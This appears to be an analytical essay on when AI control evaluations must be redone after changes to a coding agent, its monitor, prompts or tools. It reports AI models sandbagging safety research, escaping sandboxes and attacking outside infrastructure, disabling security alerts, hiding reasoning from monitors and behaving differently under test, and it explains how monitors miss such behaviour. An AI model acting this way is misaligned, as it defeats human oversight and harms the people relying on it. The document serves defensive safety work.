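| Evidence | Declared dependencies | Minor monitor update | Major monitor update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 red-team attempts, none successful | Critical: coding model, monitor, review rule. Relevant: prompts, tools | Retest | Invalid |
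| Comparison of the red team's ability with the coding model's | Critical: coding model. Relevant: tools. Peripheral: monitor | No effect | Review |
| Checks that the monitor is not working against the company | Critical: monitor | Retest | Invalid |
| Test that agents cannot communicate with one another | Critical: permissions, network settings | No effect | No effect |
| Trial of how well reviewers spot harmful code | Critical: daily workload, review rule. Relevant: monitor | Review | Retest |

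After a minor update, the company could keep using the agent until the retest deadline, but it could not use the old 300 attempts to justify giving the agent new permissions. Whoever authorised the system would have to review it again. After a major update, the claim that the miss rate is at most 1% would be unresolved, and the company would need fresh attempts to restore it.

The reviewers' trial appears in the table because the monitor determines which tasks they read. A new monitor may send them longer or more confusing tasks, even though the number stays at 100 a day. The company always reviews the 1% of tasks that the monitor ranks as most suspicious, so a monitor that ranks tasks badly produces as many tasks to review as a good one, and the normal daily count could hide the problem.

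Whether an update is classed as "minor" or "major" matters a great deal, and the people who want to install it may be the ones who decide. A monitor with the same name and a slightly higher version number could have gone through a new round of training. It would be safer to treat any change to a trained network's weights as major unless somebody can justify a lower class.

The company should also fill in the table before it installs the update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises developers to work out early in a change what evidence they will need, because they may have to alter the process to obtain it. Here, the company might want both monitors to score the same tasks for a few weeks, which it would need to arrange before switching off the old one.

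### Claims reopened without a planned change

Evidence can also go out of date when nobody has filed a change request. Mirto and colleagues mention agents whose memory fills with outdated assumptions, tools whose behaviour changes without notice, and shifts in the work itself. Any of these can make a claim stale even if the system has never failed a test. The researchers want developers to write down in advance what would invalidate a claim, what signal would give enough warning, and how much to retest. Otherwise, developers may learn from monitoring that something has changed without knowing whether the system is still acceptable.

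An operational safety indicator supplies such a signal. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an indicator as a quantity measured against a threshold over a set period or number of uses. They link each indicator to a claim, an assumption or a safeguard in the safety case. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the line along the runway. If the camera system goes wrong, a backup must disengage it. The backup's indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations under specified conditions. A third failure would cast doubt on the claim that the backup works, even if the aircraft never left the runway.

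Jaradat uses contracts similarly, comparing the failure rate a component guarantees with the rate engineers observe in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) treats a persistent alert as a change to the system, like a software update, so the alert reopens the claims that depend on it. Each claim has a label giving the estimated effort of producing its evidence again, so that engineers can automatically rerun checks that need little effort and save their own time for the important ones.

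For the coding company, useful indicators might include the number of tasks per day, the time reviewers spend on each task, and the number of messages between agents, which could have a threshold of zero. Nobody had decided to connect the OpenAI agents that METR found communicating with one another, so a register updated only through change requests would still have listed the evidence of their isolation as valid. A message count could have prompted a review of the claim that they were isolated, provided it covered the route the agents used.

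The company cannot rely on counting successful sabotage, because sabotage that gets past the safeguards may leave no trace. A month with none recorded could mean that the agent tried nothing or that nobody noticed. Under Srivastava's rule, a lack of reports from an unmonitored part of the system leaves a claim unresolved and never counts as evidence of safety. The company could instead plant harmful tasks, say 50 a month, and count how many get through. In six months, that would match the size of the original test. It would reveal tired reviewers or a declining monitor, but like a replay of the old attempts, it would not show what a new coding model could do.

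### If changing anything changes everything

Everything so far assumes that people can say what depends on what. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gives a reason to doubt this, a principle it calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes all its input signals, so a change in one can alter the weight the model gives to every other. The same applies to training settings, the choice of data and almost any other adjustment.

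They describe other ways dependencies go unnoticed. Other teams may start using a model's output without telling anyone. At the coding company, somebody might find the monitor's scores in a log and let low-scoring code skip a later security check. The next monitor update would then affect that check, though no record connects the two. Correcting an error in a model's input can also make the model worse if it has adapted to the error. A threshold set by hand for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

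If machine learning systems usually behave this way, a register of declared dependencies will usually be incomplete. It could be worse than no register, because an empty cell looks like a finding that nothing depends on that component. The engineers whom de la Vara and colleagues surveyed often had trouble working out how a change would affect safety, even though their systems were far easier to trace than machine learning systems.

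Srivastava's first rule partly answers this problem: a missing declaration should itself force a retest, so a company can't skip a test because it doesn't know what the evidence depends on. As written, though, the rule applies only to records that declare no dependencies at all, and the isolation test in the table declares two. If the testers had also relied on the monitor to spot messages between agents without declaring it, the rule would not apply, and the monitor update would be classed as having "no effect" on the test.

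The rule needs to work for each component separately. Srivastava names ten kinds of component, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring. Every record could have an entry for each kind, with a reason wherever the entry is "none", and anything left blank could count as a critical dependency. A team that wants to avoid retests could still write "none" everywhere, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the entries by changing a component that supposedly doesn't matter, repeating part of the test, and seeing whether the result changes.

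Sculley and colleagues recommend access controls, so that nobody can use a model's output unnoticed, and frozen copies of inputs that would otherwise change without warning. They also describe a tool that lets engineers label data sources and features, and automatically checks that every dependency has a label. They say such tools can make changes much safer, but give no figures.

The principle also applies mainly to what happens inside a trained model and to the systems that use its output. It is a good reason to treat a retrained monitor as new, but not to doubt a limit on the agent's file access that ordinary code enforces. However, the most important evidence in a control evaluation concerns a chain of influence in which the coding model's output goes to the monitor and the monitor's scores determine what people read. The objection is largely right about that chain, and in the table a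 major monitor update leaves only one of the five items unaffected. A register can save the company some work on evidence about permissions and isolation, but the company will usually still have to repeat the red team's attempts.

### Many small changes

Srivastava's sixth rule could easily let small changes add up without a review. Under this rule, if a prompt is a relevant dependency, a patch to it has no effect on the evidence. A company could patch its prompt every week for a year and end up with an entirely different prompt, without ever having to review the evidence. The same could happen with minor changes to any peripheral component.

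Jaradat and Graydon's simple version check doesn't have this problem, because it flags every newer version, however small the difference, but it also raises many false alarms. A compromise would be to measure each change from the configuration the testers used, which the register already holds, rather than from last week's version. Fifty-two patches to a prompt would then count as one large change, and testers would retest the evidence once the combined difference was no longer small.

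That compromise measures how much the system has changed, not how much riskier it has become. Two short edits might add more risk than fifty long ones, especially if each of the two weakens a different safeguard. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for the loss of safety that occurs when operators relax one safeguard to improve performance and the lack of accidents encourages them to relax another. The operators mean no harm, and each step may look reasonable.

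Their taxiing aircraft example shows how this can stay hidden. In 32 invented flight tests, the backup fails eight times, for an estimated reliability of 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the backup acts, to get more traffic through the runway. Judged by the original requirement, the backup now fails on four of ten occasions. With all the data combined, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category doesn't change, so the decision looks acceptable. The operator next delays the emergency braking too, which raises the chance to 24 in 100,000. That is about 15 times the approved level and breaches the system's safety target, even though there may have been no accidents.

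Two precautions would have caught the drift earlier. Denney and Pai divide the current risk by the approved risk, and this ratio was already about 1.5 after the first change. They also insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement after relaxing the safeguard. If the operator had changed the definition of failure to match the new setting, some of the four failures might not have been counted. Under the original definition, four failures in ten exceed the indicator's limit of two, so the first change alone would have reopened the claim.

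The coding company could do the same by keeping its approved miss rate of 1% and its definition of a harmful attempt constant, and measuring every later version against both. It would have less data than an airline, because aircraft taxi constantly and their safeguards fail often enough to count, while the company may see no real sabotage attempts in a year. It would have to rely on planted tasks and repeated red-team tests, and a few dozen of these cannot distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. The company therefore still needs a limit on accumulated change, even if it has to choose that limit by judgement.

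## Replacing or retraining the untrusted model

According to the coding company's register, installing a new coding model would invalidate the 300 red-team attempts and the comparison of the red team's ability with the model's. Those two items support most of the safety argument, so the company would like to know whether any change to the model is small enough to keep them valid. Every change probably invalidates at least part of the evaluation, but some put much less of it at risk than others.

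If an update only makes the model worse behaved, the miss rate measured in the control evaluation still applies, because the evaluation already assumed a hostile model. The company does depend more on its safeguards, though. At a miss rate of 1%, a model that goes from never attempting sabotage to making 200 attempts a year will get about two of them past the safeguards each year.

The miss rate itself may no longer be accurate when the model gets better at evading safeguards or its reasoning gets harder to follow. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Researchers call the usefulness of this reasoning to a monitor its monitorability.

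### Five kinds of change

A new generation of model mainly weakens the assumption that the red team is at least as capable as the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is an example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's judgment that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and links the increase to research and engineering abilities far beyond those of earlier models. Evidence that a red team could outdo Anthropic's previous model therefore did not establish that it could outdo Mythos Preview.

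People also tend to give harder work to a more capable model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. Harder tasks consistently came with less monitorable reasoning. If large coding agents follow the same pattern, tasks written to test the old model will be easier to monitor than the new model's real work, and the test will understate the miss rate.

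Changing the model can also weaken isolation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with that model, describes an incident during outside testing in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. The coding company's register lists only permissions and network settings as dependencies of the isolation test, so under the register the test would stay valid after a change of model. The register should also list the coding model, because a more capable model may find a flaw that the old one missed.

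A model may keep the same name after further training. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testers gave two successive versions of Mythos Preview the start of a session in which small actions had already undermined some research. The earlier version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The extra training therefore lowered the rate by 5 percentage points, more than the 4-point difference between the later version and Claude Opus 4.6.

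Those figures describe how the model tends to behave, which a control evaluation doesn't rely on. A bigger worry is that further training could make the model's reasoning less useful to the monitor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever another model detected misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that new training practices or model designs could leave developers unable to read a model's reasoning. Further training could therefore invalidate a control evaluation without making the model more capable.

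Fine-tuned variants can also look unchanged when they are not. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The test measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model turned them down about 1 percentage point less often than a version trained only on correct answers, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model turned them down 30 points less often. On medical questions it had not seen, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

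Kaplan used two small models, chat questions and deliberately bad data, so a company that fine-tunes on its own code should expect a smaller shift. But someone could have cited a clean test result to argue that this variant was practically the same model. Fine-tuning on the company's code also reduces the red team's advantage in having inside knowledge of how the company works, since the model may learn some of the same information.

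An operator can also change what a model does without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer before each answer. In two sets of tests by Anthropic, extended reasoning did not raise Mythos 5.1's success rate, although one would expect it to make the model more capable and so threaten the red team's lead. The model had to complete a harmful side task along with its ordinary work without alerting a monitor. On LinuxArena, which uses realistic software environments, it succeeded in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 14% with it on. On SHADE-Arena, extended reasoning made almost no difference. The model succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning and about 25% when the monitor could not.

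In these tests, extra reasoning helped the model little and gave the monitor more to read. Another model might show the opposite pattern, so the coding company should test every reasoning setting its agents may use. It should also record the setting in the baseline configuration, which people could easily forget to do because changing the setting doesn't change the model's name or weights.

A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed configuration to record as a baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it may know more about exploiting software because it has worked with security researchers. It may refuse less because people who push back on a refusal usually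 have a legitimate reason. It may also have learned which kinds of questions come from testers. Nobody chose these changes, and no single interaction marks the start of a new version.

Replacing or retraining the untrusted model could invalidate nearly every assumption behind the control evaluation, including the assumption that copies of the model are isolated from each other. If all copies of an agent share weights that are updated from each copy's experience, the others could learn from one copy's failed attempt even if the copies never exchange messages.

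The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what the model learns and triggering a new evaluation when it drifts too far from its tested state, though it says none of its proposals is fully developed. One problem with continuous testing is that the model may learn from the tests. In January 2026 the initiative also wrote that this kind of learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale. A company that wanted it sooner could collect the lessons separately and release them as numbered versions. The evaluation problem would then be the same as for further training of a fixed model.

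### Why version numbers are a poor guide

Anthropic updated its Mythos model from 5 to 5.1 in September 2026 and to 5.2 in November. Both updates raised the version number by 0.1, but the second improved the model's capability much more. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with widely overlapping error ranges. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi estimates from the same index that the model's chance of success at a given task nearly doubled from 5.1 to 5.2.

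Behaviour changed at both steps. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it.

| | Mythos 5 to 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Small gain, within the error ranges | Chance of success at a given task nearly doubled |
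| Use of off-limits credentials or files | Fell from 39% to 21% of scenarios | Fell from 21% to 3.1% |
| Voiced suspicion of being in a test | In line with earlier models | More frequent than in any other recent Claude model |
| Ability to do harm unnoticed | Highest yet on one of two tests | Higher again |

A rule that required a full evaluation for version 6 but not for version 5.2 would have missed the larger change. The results in the last three rows also changed in different directions. The model left off-limits resources alone far more often, but it became more capable of hiding harm and more inclined to suspect a test. These changes can't be summarized in a single number. Anthropic says the model's suspicion also makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

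Whole-number releases can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes how the risk verdicts followed from that comparison, with Opus 5 judged not to cross any threshold that Mythos had not crossed. This is sensible for a developer that has already assessed the stronger model. But a customer upgrading from Opus 4.8 has no such result to rely on, and Opus 5 was substantially more capable than Opus 4.8. The coding company needs to compare the new model with the one in its own baseline configuration, whatever the developer has tested.

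Newer models have also been better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. In each family of closed models, the newest release scored highest. Google's models went from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's went from 0.76 to 0.89, although the model that scored 0.76 was smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

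A test that worked on one version can therefore be useless for the next. Anthropic withheld the full results of an older set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some later models followed the same trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did, although it improved on most measures of alignment.

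Monitorability has changed less predictably. Illegible or misleading reasoning was slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when told to. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. Developers have to measure monitorability again for each version, since neither the version number nor general capability predicts it well.

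### The argument for carrying a result over

Developers already reuse arguments about one model for the next. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the core argument of its August 2026 risk report largely still applied, and updated the individual claims that the new model affected. The blogger thezvi approves of this format and thinks frequent releases more or less require it, but fears that developers will dismiss each small change and keep repeating an argument after it stops being credible.

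Applied to the coding company, the argument has four premises:

1. The new model resembles the old one in everything that affects the safeguards.
2. The test cases still represent the agent's real work.
3. The system's failures do not depend on whether the model is in a test.
4. The red team is at least as able as the new model.

If all four hold, the old result still applies and the miss rate is at most 1%.

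Mythos 5.1 shows how hard the first premise is to establish. On LinuxArena, it succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had since installed a stronger monitor, so it also compared the two models' success rates, each against the monitor in use at its time. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time against the old monitor, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded 14% of the time against the new one with extended reasoning on and 22% with it off. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when first deployed.

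Comparing whole systems is the right approach, and comparing against Mythos Preview avoids the drift that thezvi worries about. But the conclusion depends on two changes cancelling out, and with reasoning off they did not, since 22% is nearly 50% higher than 15%. How much this matters depends on how many of Anthropic's agents run without reasoning. The coding company had no safety margin, so it could not have tolerated even a small part of the difference.

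Behavioural comparisons also have limited precision, so they can miss a change that matters. Kaplan's test could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that almost always gave the acceptable answer, but in models with more varied answers the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points.

Knowing how the new model was developed would help. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier AI that rest mainly on tests at the point of deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the safety argument. For a new coding model, the developer could document what changed in training and whether any of it rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. This record would give the coding company better grounds for the first premise than test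 scores alone, but the company would have to get it from the developer.

The second premise can fail because people ask more of a better model. If engineers at the coding company start giving their agent week-long projects, the old test tasks no longer represent its work. Developers also have less experience with a new model in real use. Anthropic conceded that its evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less.

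### Models that behave differently in tests

Engineers who design against accidents can usually assume the third premise. A fault in a brake controller will show up on a test bench as readily as on the road if the conditions are the same. A realistic simulation would have exposed the overflow in Ariane 5's software for the same reason. When engineers are unsure, they can make the test more realistic or run it more often.

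A model with aims of its own has a reason to behave well in a test, because its developers may retrain or withdraw it if it fails. Its failures then depend on whether it is being tested, so more testing doesn't help much. If the coding company checked 3,000 times whether its agent would sabotage code, a hostile model that recognised the checks could pass every one.

Even a model with no hidden aims can behave better in tests than it otherwise would. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (September 2025) reports that the model showed awareness of being in a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic suspected a harmless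 cause, that a test reminds the model of its principles. But the test result was still too favourable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment with the same implication, in which inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed its rate of covert actions.

Developers cannot rely on the model to mention its suspicions that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, internal signals suggested that the model suspected a test but did not write this down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such suspicions very often.

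Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being able to control that difference can diverge substantially. Testers can also reduce the effect of test recognition by using realistic tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks make a model suspicious, and real use contains the same mix of tasks, the model will be about as suspicious in real use, so the test remains reasonably representative. This reasoning doesn't apply to clues that come from the test environment, such as an implausibly empty file system.

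Defenders of control evaluations usually reply that these evaluations don't need the third premise, because the red team chooses the harmful behaviour. This reply is strong, and it is the main reason to prefer a control evaluation to a test of the model's good behaviour when the model might be hostile.

It works fully only if the red team can supply the effort as well as choose the harm. In Anthropic's tests of covert ability, the model being assessed is instructed to carry out the harmful task itself. If a hostile model held back, its low success rate would look like evidence that the safeguards work. The evaluation would then depend on the premise about testing again, because the red team chose that model as the attacker.

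Even if the red team avoids this problem, the argument now depends entirely on the fourth premise, which gets weaker as models improve. The red team's advantages, such as inside knowledge and the chance to try again, stay roughly the same from one release to the next, while the model's ability grows. Suppose the red team had exactly matched the old model. If a new model succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often against the same safeguards, as Mythos 5.1 did on one test, the company's upper bound of 1% would become 1.6% to 2.1%. Ratios from one test may not transfer to another company's safeguards, but even a much smaller increase would invalidate a bound with no margin.

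The red team could try to keep up by using AI models. The ones most likely to match the new model are the new model itself and its close relatives, which the company has no better reason to trust. Weaker models that the company does trust can still help, and people may find ways to combine them that outperform any single model. We don't know whether such a team can stay ahead for many generations, and the company needs fresh evidence for each new model that the team is still ahead.

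The argument that earlier evaluation results carry over therefore fails for a new generation of model unless the company has compared the red team with the new model. The argument may hold more easily for a model that has only been fine-tuned or briefly trained further, provided the company measures its covert ability and monitorability rather than inferring them from the version number.

### Capability tests as a trigger

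Measuring a model's capabilities takes much less work than repeating a control evaluation. A company could therefore run capability tests on every new model, and repeat the full evaluation only when the tests show that the safety margin, meaning the red team's lead over the model, is used up.

Suppose the company has 200 tasks that measure the ability to do harm unnoticed. The red team succeeds at 60 of them, or 30%, and the old model at 20, or 10%. A new model then succeeds at 36, or 18%. Allowing for chance, the new model's true success rate could be as high as about 23% and the red team's as low as about 25%, so the red team is probably still better at these tasks and the company keeps its old result. If a later model succeeds at 54 tasks, or 27%, the ranges overlap and the company repeats the evaluation.

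Anthropic applies a similar idea to some of its capability assessments. It says it may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. This is reasonable for small updates, and it directs effort towards the models that need it most.

Whether a new model triggers a repeat evaluation can depend on which test the company uses. Mythos 5.1 far outperformed Mythos Preview on LinuxArena but did no better on SHADE-Arena, although the two tests measure much the same ability. A trigger tied only to SHADE-Arena would have missed the change. The company should also avoid guessing when the next repeat will be due. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's jump in capability as a one-time event. About ten weeks later, thezvi reports, Anthropic found that a lasting change in the rate of progress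 fitted the scores better.

Capability tests can also miss a loss of monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability can decline as capability improves, so a model might stay well below the red team's score on general tasks while its reasoning becomes less useful to the monitor. The company should measure monitorability as a second trigger. Emmons and colleagues propose rating whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They describe their method as a complement to adversarial testing, because it measures a model's ordinary reasoning and not its reasoning when it is trying to evade a monitor.

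Deliberate underperformance is the most serious problem. A hostile model that could succeed at 35% of the company's tasks might recognise the test and succeed at only 18%. The trigger would not fire, and the company would keep relying on a red team that the model had overtaken. Under this rule, the decision whether to hold a control evaluation would depend on the third premise, which the control evaluation itself had avoided. Tests of awareness have the same weakness. Li and colleagues note that their method assumes models answer honestly, and that nobody has tested this assumption.

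Developers look for signs of underperformance. Anthropic examined 500 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and its grading model scored them all at 1 or lower out of 10 for such signs. This gives some reassurance about crude cases. But the samples did not include transcripts from the tests of covert ability, and a grader that reads transcripts could miss a model that held back without writing anything about it.

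A high score on a capability test is easier to trust than a low one, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. The coding company can therefore safely treat a high score as a reason to repeat its control evaluation early. It should not skip an evaluation because of a low score alone, especially for a new-generation model, which would be best able to score low on purpose if it were hostile.

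## Changing the monitor, prompts, tools or scale of use

Changing the monitor, prompts, tools or scale of use can invalidate a control evaluation even if the untrusted model stays the same. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that developers design safeguards around the capabilities and operating conditions they have assessed. A change to the tools or environment therefore calls for a reassessment, just as a change of model does. But the reassessment can be much smaller than a full evaluation. Some changes need just a count or a recalculation, and only a few need hundreds of new red-team attempts.

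### A new monitor

Suppose the coding company wants to install a better monitor. Nine in ten of the red team's attempts hide flaws in code, and the rest leak data. Leaving the human reviewers aside, the old monitor misses 0.8% of each kind. The new one misses 0.2% of the hidden flaws and 5% of the leaks, which lowers the overall miss rate on the red team's mix to 0.68%. But a hostile model chooses what to attempt, and if it only leaks data, it gets past the new monitor 5% of the time.

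A retest with the usual 300 attempts could easily fail to detect this, because only 30 would be leaks and the new monitor would have about a 21% chance of catching them all. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of leaks, the red team needs about 300 leak attempts.

The company can start by running both monitors on the stored attempts and reading every attempt that only the old monitor caught. This takes little work, but it favours the new monitor, because the red team developed those attempts against the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model released in September 2026, reports a related effect. On a fixed set of attacks meant to make models give harmful help, Astra refused more often than older models. OpenAI had expected this, since the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. It used old attacks for regression tests and also ran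 new rounds of red-teaming. The coding company needs to use both old and new attempts, with enough new ones of each serious kind.

Scores may also mean something different under the new monitor. If the company automatically blocks any task that scores above 80 out of 100, and the new monitor rarely gives more than 70, the block stops working without an error message. Engineers can score the same few weeks of tasks with both monitors and move the threshold until it blocks about as many tasks as before. They then have to check that the harmful attempts still score above the threshold, because the new monitor may be blocking different tasks even if the number is the same.

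The company's review rule avoids the threshold problem because people read the 100 most suspicious tasks whatever their scores. But whether a harmful attempt is among those 100 depends on how the monitor scores the thousands of honest tasks. The company therefore has to test a new monitor on harmful attempts mixed into a normal day's work, rather than testing it on the attempts alone.

A monitor's performance also depends on its prompt. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's monitoring system, describes a comparison of monitors built on three OpenAI models. The monitor using GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caught significantly more cases than those using GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the advantage came from the monitoring prompt, which it had optimised for Sol. If the coding company changes its monitor's model but keeps the old prompt, the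 new monitor may perform worse than both the old monitor and the new model with a prompt tuned for it. The company should tune the prompt first and then test it with the new model.

OpenAI's monitoring works in layers. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the untrusted model's internal activity, an AI reviewer reads what the probes flag, and AI investigators examine what the reviewer flags before the system alerts a person. Changing an early layer changes what the later ones receive. To check the probes, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. For the coding company, a 5% sample of the tasks nobody reads would be about 495 a day. That is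 too many for its staff to read, but a second AI monitor could read them and give early warning if the first had started to miss things.

A monitor can receive less to read even when the monitor itself hasn't changed. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that they estimated about 10% of the internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The Stack reports that in UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long runs through the ordinary user interface. A monitor that relied on those summaries would have had little to read. After any change to logging or data feeds, the smallest sufficient test is to measure the share of tasks that reached the monitor complete. This test needs no red team, and if the share has fallen,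 engineers should repair the feed before they test anything else.

The METR and Redwood test also shows how quickly such results become outdated. METR and Redwood examined the version of the system that OpenAI used until 21 July. By the time they published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI had greatly expanded the system.

### When a better monitor deserves less trust

The more capable a monitor is, the riskier it is for the company to assume that it is not working against its developer. Astra's behavior is a reason to take this risk seriously. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI experiment in which Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when matched coding tasks were presented as AI capabilities work, and about 10% when they were presented as safety research. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the underperformance in real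 sessions, where their monitors mostly did not flag it. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way.

One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model underperforms on tasks it treats as dubious instead of openly refusing them. The experiment tested writing code, not monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra would be a bad monitor. Still, monitoring is safety work, and a model may put less effort into it than its general ability would suggest.

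Planted harmful tasks may not expose a monitor that lets things through selectively, so the company could keep running the old, weaker monitor beside the new one and have people review the cases where they disagree. Lu recommends using supervisors that differ in their models, evidence or methods, but warns that they may still overlook the same risks, so their agreement does not establish safety. Two monitors from the same model family as the coding agent would therefore be a poor choice.

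Running both monitors also changes the review rule. If each monitor fills 50 of the 100 daily places, a task must rank in the top 0.5% of either monitor's list to be sure of review, instead of the top 1% of a single list. The company can check the effect using stored scores. It would also have to pay for more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring already adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

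### Rewording a prompt

People edit prompts more casually than they replace models, but recent measurements show that a prompt can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

The largest effect comes from OpenAI's study of its own security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt that customers get. OpenAI changed both at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the prompt's wording. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report on the incident.

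UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests better isolate the effect of the wording. Astra completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such attacks much less often once the testers stated that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Even under the old wording, Astra had often recognised the limits of its task and gone beyond them anyway.

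Well-meant instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. thezvi reports that when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to be careful, the gap between its work on capabilities and its work on safety grew by 50%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case from everyday use in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover automatic monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

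Most of these figures measure how often a model misbehaves, not the miss rate, so the company shouldn't weaken its safeguards because a prompt makes its agent behave better. The miss rate changes only if the new wording affects what the safeguards can see or do. Even a harmless-looking sentence can have this effect. When researchers told Astra it was being monitored, it sometimes wrote down substantially less of its reasoning, which left a monitor with less to read.

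After an edit to the agent's prompt, the smallest sufficient retest is to compare the old and new prompts on ordinary work. The company could run a few hundred tasks with each and compare how much reasoning the agent writes and how the monitor scores it. It should also add a small batch of red-team attempts made under the new prompt, because the stored attempts came from an agent following the old prompt. If the agent now writes much less reasoning, or honest tasks receive noticeably different scores, the red team has to repeat all its attempts. In the Slack case, the remedy is instead to remove the agent's permission to disable alerts, so that no wording can lead it to do so.

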